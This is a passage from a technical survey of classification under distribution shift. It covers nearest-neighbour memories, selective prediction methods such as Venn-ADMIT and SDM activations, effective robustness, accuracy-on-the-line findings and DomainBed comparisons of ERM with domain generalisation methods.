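Other memories use labels that take even less effort to collect. In *Memory-Modular Classification*, Kang, Iscen and colleagues (2025) searched the web for each class name and stored the resulting images, using the search term as a noisy label. Their baseline was CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. A plain vote over neighbours was better than CLIP on eight of eleven datasets and averaged 59.5% accuracy against CLIP's 55.2%. It was much worse on ImageNet, at 55.7% against 66.7%.

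Kang and colleagues got better results by training a small additional network to combine the retrieved images and text with the input. After training on four labelled images per ImageNet class, this system averaged about 66% over the same datasets. The memory could still be replaced for a new set of classes without changing any weights, but the system had first been trained to use one.

Deleting a stored example is as easy as adding one, which helps when someone withdraws permission to use a photograph. But the frozen network may also have learned from that photograph during training. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training the network only on abstract images generated by simple programs. Real photographs appear only in the memory, so deleting one removes its influence completely.

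### When new examples don't help

With the memory filled from ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' best network reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.9% for a network trained on ImageNet. The stored images and labels were the same, so the 31-point difference must come from which neighbours each network finds. The abstract-image network matched one picture of a balance to an image from a different class that had similar metal parts and a similar dial. Such a network has never learned which parts belong to one object. A grammar detector used on a new kind of text could fail in the same way. Storing more labelled text would then help only where the detector still places inputs with the same label close together.

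The new examples also have to look like the inputs. Kang and colleagues' vote scored 37.3% on satellite images, below CLIP's 43.0%. A web search for "forest" probably returns mostly photographs taken from the ground, which have the right label but don't look much like satellite images.

Wrong or vague labels are a separate problem. Sentence labels, for instance, mark even the correct words in a faulty sentence as errors. In Schmaltz's results for the detector trained on sentence labels, replacing the stored sentence labels with token labels for the same sentences raised the decision rule's precision from 56% to 76%. Recall fell from 24% to 19%, so the combined score rose only from 44.1 to 46.9. For the min-max detector, the combined score fell slightly.

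In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added datastores to three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. One datastore held general text such as Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and the other held mathematics textbooks. Each lowered perplexity on text like its own but raised it on the other kind. For Llama 2, the general datastore lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 9.74 and raised it on mathematics from 7.90 to 8.75. The smallest datastore weight $\lambda$ they considered was 0.1, so even a useless datastore always influenced the predictions.

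The datastores often helped slightly with tasks such as judging sentiment, but they mostly made reasoning worse. Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the general-text datastore and to 13.5% with the textbook datastore. Most of the other losses were smaller, and a few results improved.

The language model alone correctly answered that Tesco is the largest supermarket chain in the UK. With the datastore, it answered Asda, because a stored news article had the words "supermarket giant" just before that name. The article's wording is similar to the question's, but only the question is about size. Other questions required combining facts from two articles, and the neighbours matched only half of each question.

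Geng and colleagues put the test questions and their answers into the datastore to separate poor retrieval from poor reasoning, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy on a set of elementary science questions rose from 55.8% to 95.6%. On two sets of questions about facts in Wikipedia, accuracy roughly doubled but reached only 46.4% and 49.9%, even with the answers in the datastore. Geng and colleagues tested no model above eight billion parameters and no datastore above 610 million tokens, so much larger ones might behave differently.

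## Using distance and agreement to decline predictions

Without labelled data from the new source, a system has nothing to add to its support set. It can still use the existing examples to check how familiar a new input is and whether similar inputs shared a label. These checks can help it decide when not to answer.

In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe selective prediction as a trade-off between coverage and risk, the error rate on the inputs that get an answer. They train language models to balance the two. Rules based on stored examples can instead leave the trained network unchanged and only decide which of its predictions to use.

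### Distance, size and agreement

The distance from an input's exemplar vector to the nearest stored one shows whether the input resembles anything in the support set. The vote doesn't reflect this, because its weights depend only on differences between distances. The distance that counts as far varies between networks. For the "at" in "giving an answer at this question", the same stored token was nearest in two of Schmaltz's grammar detectors, but its distance was 44.0 in the detector trained on token labels and 63.3 in the min-max one. Any limit on distance therefore has to come from held-out data for the particular network.

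The size of the vote, $|f_{\text{KNN}}(x)|$, is usually small when the neighbours are split between the classes or when the network's scores for them are weak.

Schmaltz and Rasooly add a measure of agreement. Starting from the nearest stored example, they count how many in a row have both a true label and a network prediction that match the vote's prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$m = \max\{\, j \le K : \hat{y}_k = y_k = \hat{y} \ \text{ for every } k \le j \,\}$$

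Here $y_k$ is the label of the $k$-th nearest example and $\hat{y}_k$ is the network's prediction for it. If the nearest example fails the test, $m = 0$. In the earlier example with three neighbours, the vote was "error" and the two nearest tokens were errors that the network had flagged, so $m = 2$. Changing the nearest token's label to "correct" left the prediction at "error" but would reduce $m$ to 0, so agreement can reveal problems that don't change the prediction.

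Schmaltz and Rasooly measured how accuracy varied with agreement and distance on held-out protein data from the source distribution, using 25 neighbours. Each cell of the table gives the vote's accuracy, with the share of all inputs in brackets.

| Agreement | All inputs | Closer inputs | Farther inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($m = 0$) | 57% (22%) | 60% (7%) | 56% (16%) |
| Full ($m = 25$) | 96% (24%) | 96% (15%) | 94% (9%) |
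| Any | 76% (100%) | 82% (43%) | 70% (57%) |

The figures imply an accuracy of about 75% for the remaining 54% of inputs, which have partial agreement. Distance is informative by itself but adds little once agreement is known. It matters more for some classes. With full agreement, accuracy on amino acids in the class "other" is 94% for closer inputs and 87% for farther ones.

### Results on news text and tweets

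Schmaltz tested limits on distance and vote size using the mixture of essays and news, with only essays in the support set. For each predicted class, the limits were the average distance and average vote size over held-out essay tokens on which the vote and the network agreed. Setting them required no token labels. The table gives $F_{0.5}$, with coverage in brackets.

| Detector's training | No limit | Size | Distance | Both |
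|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token labels | 42.5 (100%) | 62.5 (58%) | 67.5 (9%) | 86.9 (5%) |
| Sentence labels | 26.3 (100%) | 46.5 (44%) | 42.6 (9%) | 67.4 (5%) |
| Sentence labels, min-max loss | 27.0 (100%) | 45.9 (41%) | 53.5 (9%) | 75.8 (5%) |

For the detector trained on token labels, the $F_{0.5}$ score doubles, but the system makes predictions for only 4,219 of 92,597 tokens. Recall includes only the real errors among those tokens, so errors among the remaining tokens do not lower the score. The 4,219 tokens may also contain a different share of errors than the full set, which would change $F_{0.5}$ even if the detector were no better at recognising errors.

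The size limit raises all three scores by about 20 points while keeping 41% to 58% of the tokens. The distance limit is far stricter, partly because it uses an average as the maximum allowed distance. It rejects the "at" from the learner's essay, whose distance of 44.0 exceeds the limit of 38.9 for flagged tokens, even though its nearest match is the same mistake. The distance rule also requires the vote's prediction to match the sentence label of the nearest stored token. Since most of the stored essay sentences probably contain an error, many correct words will have their nearest match in a faulty sentence and be rejected, however close that match is.

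For film reviews, Schmaltz applied similar limits to individual words and accepted a review's predicted sentiment if at least about 10% of its words passed. At this minimum, every accepted prediction on the development reviews was correct. On new reviews from the same source, the rule accepted 16% of predictions and raised accuracy from 92.8% to 96.2%. On tweets, it accepted 12% and raised accuracy only from 77.8% to 81.4%, so about 107 of the 576 accepted predictions were wrong.

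A stricter rule also required between 5 and 15 words to pass the limits on distance and size. On average, only about one word per tweet did, so hardly any tweet could have five. The rule accepted one tweet out of 4,750, and the prediction for that tweet was correct. It therefore screens out tweets in general but does little to separate right predictions from wrong ones. On the original reviews, the stricter rule cut the number accepted from 78 to 43 but still accepted the same three wrong predictions, so accuracy among those accepted fell to 93.0%. At least one of those three reviews had a wrong or ambiguous label.

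### The network's own confidence

A network's own score can also serve as a measure of confidence, and it requires no stored examples. Schmaltz sorted predictions on essays and news by the size of this score and, separately, by the size of the vote. The vote indicated reliability at least as well as the score for all three detectors.

For the min-max detector, the top quarter of the vote's flags has a precision of 50.7%, compared with 43.1% for the top quarter of the network's. But the vote flags fewer tokens, so its top quarter is smaller, which favours it in this comparison. Interpolating between the published figures gives a rough comparison at equal numbers of flags.

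| Flags kept | Network's precision | Vote's precision (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,831 | 43.1% | 46% |
| 3,662 | 33.5% | 34% |
| 5,493 | 28.1% | 28% |

The vote's lead over the network is about three percentage points for the strongest flags and disappears as the system keeps more flags. For tokens predicted to be correct, the quarters are nearly equal in size. In the most confident quarter, 97.8% of the vote's predictions and 96.4% of the network's are right.

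These figures compare only the size of the vote with the size of the network's score. They do not show how much distance or agreement would add at equal coverage.

### The Venn-ADMIT procedure

Limits such as an average distance don't say how accurate the accepted predictions will be. Schmaltz and Rasooly's Venn-ADMIT procedure estimates this from labelled source data that the network did not train on. They aim for at least 90% accuracy in each class among the accepted predictions. One part of the held-out data is for fitting the vote, and the rest forms two calibration sets. For each new input, the procedure has four steps:

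1. Compute the vote's prediction, the agreement $m$ and the distance to the nearest training example.
2. Find the calibration examples with the same $m$ and a similar distance. These form the input's partition. "Similar" means within one standard deviation, measured on calibration examples that have some agreement and a correct prediction.
3. Use the first calibration set to find which classes are plausible. For each class, take the examples in the partition that truly belong to it and find the probability that about 90% of them exceed for that class. The class is plausible for the new input if the vote gives it a higher probability than this. The predicted class always counts as plausible. If any other class does too, decline.
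4. In the second calibration set, take the examples in the partition with the same prediction and the same single plausible class. Estimate the accuracy from their labels, and decline if the estimate is below 90%.

Suppose the group in the last step has $n$ examples, of which $n_c$ carry the predicted label. The procedure adds the new input to the group, trying each possible label in turn, and keeps the lowest estimate:

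$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_c}{n + W}$$

In the basic version, $W$ is 1, so with 950 correct predictions among 1,000 examples, $\hat{p}$ is 0.949 and the system answers. Schmaltz and Rasooly also use a larger $W$ when the calibration examples closest to the new input mostly belong to other groups. With $W = 100$ and the same counts, the estimate falls to 0.864 and the system declines. It also declines if the first calibration set has too few examples of any class in the partition, usually fewer than 1,000.

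The table compares the procedure with two others on sentiment. Both use conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible labels, and both give an answer only if the set contains a single label. APS uses the network's class probabilities. The localised version uses the vote and gives more weight to calibration examples close to the new input.

| Method | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: coverage | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: coverage |
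|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, always answering | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| APS | 96% | 92% | 86% | 61% |
| Localised conformal | 95% | 88% | 94% | 28% |
| Venn-ADMIT | 94% | 76% | 95% | 29% |

On tweets, Venn-ADMIT reaches its target, while APS answers twice as often and misses it. This comparison can't show which method ranks predictions better, because a stricter threshold on the network's probabilities would also lower coverage and probably raise accuracy. On the reviews, APS is slightly more accurate than Venn-ADMIT at much higher coverage. The localised method's results on tweets are nearly identical to Venn-ADMIT's, so much of the benefit may come from comparing each tweet with similar reviews.

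On essays and news, Venn-ADMIT makes predictions for 5% of tokens and is 99% accurate on them. Labelling every token "correct" would be about 93% accurate, so the result for real errors is more informative. Venn-ADMIT makes predictions for fewer than 930 of the roughly 6,300 real errors, and 92% of those predictions are right.

Venn-ADMIT also needs a lot of labelled data. The sentiment network was trained on 3,400 reviews, and fitting and calibration used another 16,000. The conformal methods had access to the same reviews. Training the network on the additional reviews instead might not help with tweets. In Schmaltz's earlier experiments, a network trained on 19,000 reviews scored 72.0% on tweets, compared with 77.8% for one trained on 3,400.

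### The assumption within partitions

The guarantee for Venn-ADMIT requires the calibration and test examples within each partition to be independent and identically distributed. The number of examples in each partition may change, so the guarantee allows for some kinds of distribution shift.

In the protein data, 22% of inputs had no agreement, 54% had partial agreement and 24% had full agreement, with accuracies of about 57%, 75% and 96%. If the shares in a target distribution were 60%, 35% and 5% and the three accuracies stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall from 76% to about 65%. A system that answered only when there was full agreement would still be right 96% of the time, but it would answer 5% of inputs instead of 24%.

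But a shift can also change the accuracy within a partition. Suppose 96% of words with full agreement and a certain distance are predicted correctly in essays, but only 70% in news. The calibration essays would still give an estimate of about 96%, and the system would keep answering. The partition records only agreement and distance, so two inputs can share both values and have little else in common. The larger $W$ helps if the new input is close to calibration examples from other groups, but not if its closest calibration examples have the same misleading signals. Checking the assumption that accuracy within a partition stays the same requires labels from the target distribution.

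### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and detection by distance

Neighbours can help to detect unreliable predictions without a vote fitted to the network. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for neighbours in every layer of a trained network instead of only near the end. For each class $c$, they count how many neighbours have a different label:

$$a(x, c) = \sum_{l} \left|\{\, i \in N_l(x) : y_i \neq c \,\}\right|$$

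where $N_l(x)$ contains the $k$ training examples nearest to $x$ in layer $l$. As in Card and colleagues' method, held-out examples turn this into a score for the class, here the share of them whose count for their own true label is at least as high. The method predicts the class with the highest score, which is also the prediction's credibility.

Suppose there are three layers with five neighbours each, and 3, 1 and 0 of the neighbours in those layers have a label other than "error". The total count is 4. If 30% of held-out examples have a count of 4 or more, the score for "error" is 0.30.

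An input may resemble one class in an early layer and another in a later layer, which lowers its credibility. Papernot and McDaniel found low credibility for unfamiliar images and for many adversarial ones. But the count of neighbours' labels doesn't include distance, so an input far from its neighbours can still have high credibility if they happen to share a label.

Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use only distance. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance from the new input to its $k$-th nearest training example. They set a threshold that accepts 95% of source inputs and treat any input with a larger distance as out-of-distribution. Using the $k$-th neighbour reduces the effect of a single stray training example. The method doesn't need the stored labels. With networks trained on ImageNet, it wrongly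 accepted far fewer unfamiliar images than a strong method that assumes normally distributed features.

Sun and colleagues found that scaling the vectors helped, but it also discards their lengths. In the invented grammar detector, the remote vector $(0, 100)$ is 97 units from the nearest stored error, $(1, 3)$, before scaling and 0.32 units from it afterwards, when the largest possible distance is 2. Whether scaling helps depends on whether the length or the direction of a network's vectors better identifies unfamiliar inputs.

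A model can classify an input correctly even when it comes from a different distribution than the training data, so detecting shifted inputs is different from detecting wrong predictions. For example, a detector trained on essays can easily classify most of the correct words in a news report. Full-spectrum detection, one of the benchmarks in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), counts shifted inputs as in-distribution if they still belong to a known class. A good system has to accept and correctly classify these inputs while rejecting those from unknown classes. A strict distance limit would probably do badly on this benchmark.

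The 2026 paper studies methods that alter a trained network's activations to make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. On two full-spectrum tests based on ImageNet, its own method performed about as well as similar ones, except ASH-S, which did best. On corrupted photographs from known classes, networks altered by these methods were on average about as accurate as the unmodified network.

### Similarity-distance-magnitude methods

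Schmaltz later dropped the fitted vote but kept the signals. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, combines agreement, distance and the size of the output in one function, called the SDM activation. It replaces softmax, the standard function that turns class scores into probabilities:

$$\text{SDM}(z)_i = \frac{(2 + m)^{\,t z_i}}{\sum_c (2 + m)^{\,t z_c}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for class $i$ from a small new layer, and $m$ is the agreement with that layer's prediction, now without the limit of 25. The number $t$ measures closeness and lies between 0 and 1. For each class, Schmaltz computes the share of held-out examples that are farther from their nearest training example than the new input is from its own, and $t$ is the lowest of these shares. An input farther away than any held-out example has $t = 0$, which makes all the classes equally probable.

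Suppose there are two classes and the score for the predicted class is 4 higher than the other. Softmax gives the prediction a probability of 0.98 whatever the input. The SDM activation gives these values:

| Agreement $m$ | Closeness $t$ | Probability of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 98 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.50 |

An input far from the training data, which was a problem for the vote, therefore gets no confidence under this method, whatever its class scores. The underlying network keeps its weights, but the new layer trains on labelled data and makes its own predictions, so this method changes the model slightly more than a threshold would.

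*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) also requires a minimum level of agreement, adjusted for the SDM probability, before the system answers. The method raises this cutoff until, in every class, about 95% of the remaining held-out examples have a true-label probability of at least 0.95. If no cutoff achieves this, the system declines every prediction.

Schmaltz trained the new layers on film reviews, then tested this rule with two language models, Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral 8x7B, on the same 4,750 tweets as before. The table gives the results for Mixtral, with a target accuracy of 95% for every method.

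| Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Accuracy when predicting "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, original output | 99% | 68% | 61% |
| Softmax, newly trained layer | about 10% | 87% | 66% |
| Bayesian final layer | 12% | 96% | 79% |
| SDM rule | 2% | 95% | 95% |

The softmax threshold on the original output is nearly useless here because the model's confidence is high for almost every tweet. The Bayesian layer, which treats its weights as uncertain, keeps predictions for six times as many tweets as the SDM rule and has slightly higher overall accuracy, but its "negative" predictions are much less reliable. The paper reports a figure of 0.9487 for the SDM rule's negative predictions, which matches 37 correct out of 39, a very small sample. Because the methods keep different numbers of predictions, a stricter threshold on the Bayesian layer might close the gap in reliability on negative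 predictions.

With Phi-3.5, the SDM rule made no mistakes on tweets but answered fewer than 2% of them. It answered about 68% of film reviews with Phi-3.5 and 74% with Mixtral, with 99% accuracy in both cases. The rule is therefore useful on the source data, but on tweets it mostly serves as a warning.

On 245 factual statements written by a language model, the rule with Phi-3.5 answered only 12%. It correctly labelled each of those "true". With Mixtral, no cutoff met the 95% requirement, so the system declined every statement.

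*Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (Schmaltz, 2025) raised the target accuracy to 99%. Schmaltz used the rule to judge whether the language model had put the last three words of a sentence in the correct order. For one fine-tuned version of Phi-3.5, accuracy was only 94% at 11% coverage on short sentences that Schmaltz treats as in-distribution. Most other results met the target, but coverage often fell sharply on longer sentences. For another fine-tuned version, it dropped from 8.1% to 0.05%.

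For a version of the small model Gemma, predictions on ordinary Wikipedia sentences had 63% coverage and 100% accuracy. But Gemma without fine-tuning solved only 0.2% of these tasks, so always predicting failure would have been right 99.8% of the time. High selective accuracy means little unless we know how easy the accepted cases were to predict.

The SDM papers and the Venn-ADMIT paper list Schmaltz's affiliation as Reexpress AI, the company that hosts the public SDM software. Tests by researchers unconnected to the company would strengthen the evidence, especially if they compared methods at equal coverage.

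### Confident errors and overall accuracy

All these rules can fail when a shifted input lands close to stored examples of the wrong class. The hypothetical grammar detector would fail this way if its representation encoded only word rarity and every rare word in the training essays was an error. The neighbours of a correctly used rare word would then all be errors that the network had flagged correctly. Agreement would be complete and the vote large, so every signal would support the false alarm.

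Something like this probably happened with some of the tweets. Venn-ADMIT's results stayed the same when Schmaltz and Rasooly restricted it to inputs with full agreement. It made predictions for about 1,380 tweets and got 5% wrong. So for roughly 70 tweets, the network had classified all 25 nearest reviews correctly, and all 25 had the sentiment it wrongly predicted for the tweet. Schmaltz also warns that the SDM probability alone can be too high for unusual data if the class scores are extreme, which is one reason for also requiring agreement.

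Declining also leaves the accuracy on all inputs unchanged. If a system has coverage $C$, then

$$A_{\text{all}} = C\,A_{\text{answered}} + (1 - C)\,A_{\text{declined}}$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy of the original predictions on that group. A good rule raises $A_{\text{answered}}$ by leaving a less accurate group behind. On tweets, the vote's overall accuracy was 79%, and Venn-ADMIT's 95% at 29% coverage means that the declined predictions were about 72% accurate. The earlier rule, with 81.4% accuracy at 12% coverage, left a group that was still 77% accurate, so it barely separated right from wrong.

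Venn-ADMIT declined to make predictions for about 3,370 tweets, including about 930 of the vote's roughly 1,000 mistakes and about 2,440 of its correct predictions. If a person judges the declined tweets well, the combined system will be much more accurate, but the person has to read 71% of all the tweets.

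## Training the same architecture on the same data in different ways

Unlike declining to predict, a different training method might correct some of a network's mistakes, even with the same architecture and labelled data. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers, and few methods have beaten ordinary training (ERM) by much under equal conditions.

### Effective robustness

To calculate effective robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, measure the source and target accuracy of many ordinary networks and fit a curve $\beta$, which gives the target accuracy to expect at each source accuracy $s$. The curve is a straight line once accuracies become log odds:

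$$\log\frac{\beta(s)}{1-\beta(s)} = a + b\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The fit determines $a$ and $b$. For a network $f$ with source accuracy $A_S(f)$ and target accuracy $A_T(f)$, the effective robustness is its height above the line:

$$\rho(f) = A_T(f) - \beta(A_S(f))$$

Taori and colleagues also use relative robustness, which is the plain gain in target accuracy over the same network without the new method.

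Suppose that $b = 1$ and $a = -0.69$, so the odds of a correct answer are half as high on the target as on the source. A network that is right on 75% of source inputs has odds of 3 to 1, so its expected odds on the target are 1.5 to 1, an accuracy of 60%. The table compares this network with three invented training methods.

| Training | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Expected from the line | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
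|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 | – |
| Method A | 80% | 67% | 67% | 0 | +7 |
| Method B | 75% | 66% | 60% | +6 | +6 |
| Method C | 60% | 50% | 43% | +7 | −10 |

Method A has the best target accuracy but no effective robustness, because any ordinary network with 80% source accuracy would do as well on the target. Method C has the most effective robustness, but its target accuracy is ten percentage points lower than that of ordinary training. A useful method therefore needs to improve both measures. Effective robustness shows whether a method does anything about the shift itself, but A is still the best choice for anyone who only wants the most accurate network for this target.

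### Synthetic and natural shifts on ImageNet

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with some method meant to improve robustness, and 30 with much more training data. Some of the distribution shifts were synthetic, made by altering existing images with noise, blur, simulated fog or small adversarial changes. Others were natural and used unaltered images, such as the new photographs in ImageNet-V2, video frames, and ObjectNet's images of objects in varied scenes.

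Source accuracy predicted the target accuracy of networks with ordinary training with an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding on ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Many of the robustness methods worked on synthetic shifts, but most gave little or no effective robustness on natural ones. Across the networks without ordinary training, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial changes.

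More training data helped more often, though the gains were small. On these dataset shifts, effective robustness was 2.1 percentage points for a network trained on 11,000 image classes and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. A network trained on Google's collection of 300 million images gained 1.1 points, which cut its drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same collection had slightly negative effective robustness.

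The kind of data probably matters more than the amount. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on fractions of the ImageNet images, from a half down to a thirty-second, accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 didn't change. Reducing the number of classes didn't change effective robustness either.

Some changes of training method helped with particular natural shifts. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, gave average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two tests of consistency between neighbouring video frames. But as with method C, target accuracy was lower. ResNet-50 networks trained this way scored on average 8.5 and 0.7 points below those trained without it.

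The results were better on ImageNet-R, the collection of stylised pictures. Combining two data augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the training images, so it needs no new labelled examples. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points, and its relative robustness rose by 5.7 points, although its denoising layers also changed the architecture. The best result with extra data was 29.1 points. A training method can therefore provide effective robustness to a natural shift, perhaps because altered training images make a network rely less on the textures that paintings and sculptures lack.

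The slope of the line also matters when comparing classifiers. Among networks more accurate than the ResNet-50 used to select ImageNet-A's photographs, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. In Geirhos and colleagues' visual-memory experiment, the vote was less accurate than the linear classifier by about 3 points on ImageNet and 12 on ImageNet-A. At that slope, the vote's lower accuracy on ImageNet could explain the whole gap on ImageNet-A.

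### Why accuracies fall on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* to see how common such lines are. They used the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. This transformation has much the same effect as taking log odds.

| Source | Target | $R^2$ of the line |
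|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise | 0.44 |

The satellite images come from WILDS, the benchmark of real shifts. On another WILDS dataset, of wildlife photographs from new cameras, networks trained from scratch followed a different line from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the fits were looser.

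On CIFAR-10, changing the size of the network, the optimiser, the length of training or the number of training images moved models along the line but not off it. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and kernel machines were on the same line as deep networks, so predicting from neighbours doesn't by itself make a model more robust on these shifts. This fits the grammar and sentiment results, although the neighbour votes in those experiments used a trained network's representation.

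Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that explains how a line could arise. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the input $x$ have $d$ features that follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, and its accuracy is

$$A_S = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

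where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the target, the mean becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\beta$ is now a fixed number, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_T) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

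The first term is a straight line on the probit scale. The last term depends on how much the classifier's weights point in the direction of the shift. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is close to zero.

For example, with $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 90% source accuracy should have about 81.5% target accuracy. If $\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and there are 100,000 features, its target accuracy will be within about 0.1 percentage points of that figure with 95% probability. With only 100 features, it could be nearly four points away.

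This derivation also shows that a successful training method would have to choose weights that suit the direction of the shift. The source data contain no information about a truly random direction, but pretraining on other data or knowledge of the task might supply some.

A training method can also help if the shift changes the spread of the data unevenly. Suppose source features vary more in some directions than in others, and the target adds the same amount of noise in every direction. Source and target accuracy then no longer follow a linear trend, and ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, improves robustness. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.44 with equal noise in all directions and 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images.

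### When source and target accuracy conflict

Under some real shifts, source and target accuracy have no linear relationship. In Camelyon17, also part of WILDS, the task is to detect whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the target images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among Miller and colleagues' networks with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. Comparing two methods on this dataset with one run of each could therefore show a large difference by chance.

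Source and target accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Imagine a version of the grammar detector that judges a share $w$ of words by rarity and the rest by grammar. Suppose that judging by grammar is right 80% of the time everywhere, while judging by rarity is right 90% of the time on essays and 30% on news. In percentage points, the detector's accuracies are

$$A_S = 80 + 10w, \qquad A_T = 80 - 50w$$

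For every point of accuracy gained on essays, the model loses five on news. If we choose the version with the highest accuracy on essays, we get $w = 1$, which is the worst choice for news.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that differed in their random starting point, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer on Camelyon17 for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all ten networks, longer training tended to raise source accuracy slightly and lower target accuracy.

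Training 24 final layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features, made the pattern clearer and produced classifiers with a much wider range of accuracies. Source and target accuracy rose together up to a point, after which target accuracy fell. The frozen features were the same throughout, so these differences come from the final layer alone.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of their choice of models. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trade-off disappeared, and the classifiers had similar source accuracies but widely varying target accuracies. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, an image dataset for studying spurious features.

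Mislabelled training data can cause the same problem. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation between source and target accuracy negative. For linear classifiers, they also prove a lower bound on target error and identify when noise and nuisance features make it large.

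Effective robustness is meaningful only if ordinary models follow a clear trend. On a dataset like Camelyon17, a fitted line is little help in judging any one network, and repeated runs of each training method are more informative. Teney and colleagues note that the best published results on Camelyon17 beat all their classifiers on both source and target data, but come from methods that add knowledge about the task. The added knowledge makes these methods useful for tumour detection, but it also means they can't be compared like for like with ERM.

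### ERM and its rivals with equal tuning

Domain generalisation methods train a model on several source domains and are meant to make it do well on a new one. Many use domain labels, for instance to look for features that have the same distribution in photographs and cartoons, in the hope that those features will also work for sketches.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with ERM on a common testbed, DomainBed. Its seven image datasets include rotated and coloured digits, wildlife photographs from different places, and objects shown in several styles. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz withheld one domain for testing, trained on the others, and repeated this for every domain.

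Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each method the same network architecture, data augmentation and number of tuning attempts. For every test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as learning rates. They repeated the entire study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. The first uses held-out examples from the source domains. The second involves withholding each source domain in turn and choosing the settings that work best on the withheld domains. The third, called the "oracle" rule, uses labelled examples from the target domain. The table shows average target accuracy over all seven datasets. CORAL and MMD train the network to produce features with similar distributions across domains, while invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains it to produce features for which the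 same final layer is best in every domain.

| How settings were chosen | ERM | CORAL | MMD | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source examples | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 66.0 |
| Withheld source domains | 63.8 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Target labels | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 69.2 |

None of the eight methods beat ERM by more than one point on average under any rule, even though they used domain labels that ERM ignored. Some gains on individual datasets were larger. For instance, with held-out source examples, MMD beat ERM by 2.1 points on the wildlife photographs but trailed it by 1.8 on DomainNet, the largest collection of styles.

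Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four standard datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspect that a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning were responsible. Much of the earlier work on two of the datasets used ResNet-18, which is smaller than their ResNet-50. If a new method beats an old ERM score, the reason may therefore be a larger network.

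### Why target labels break the comparison

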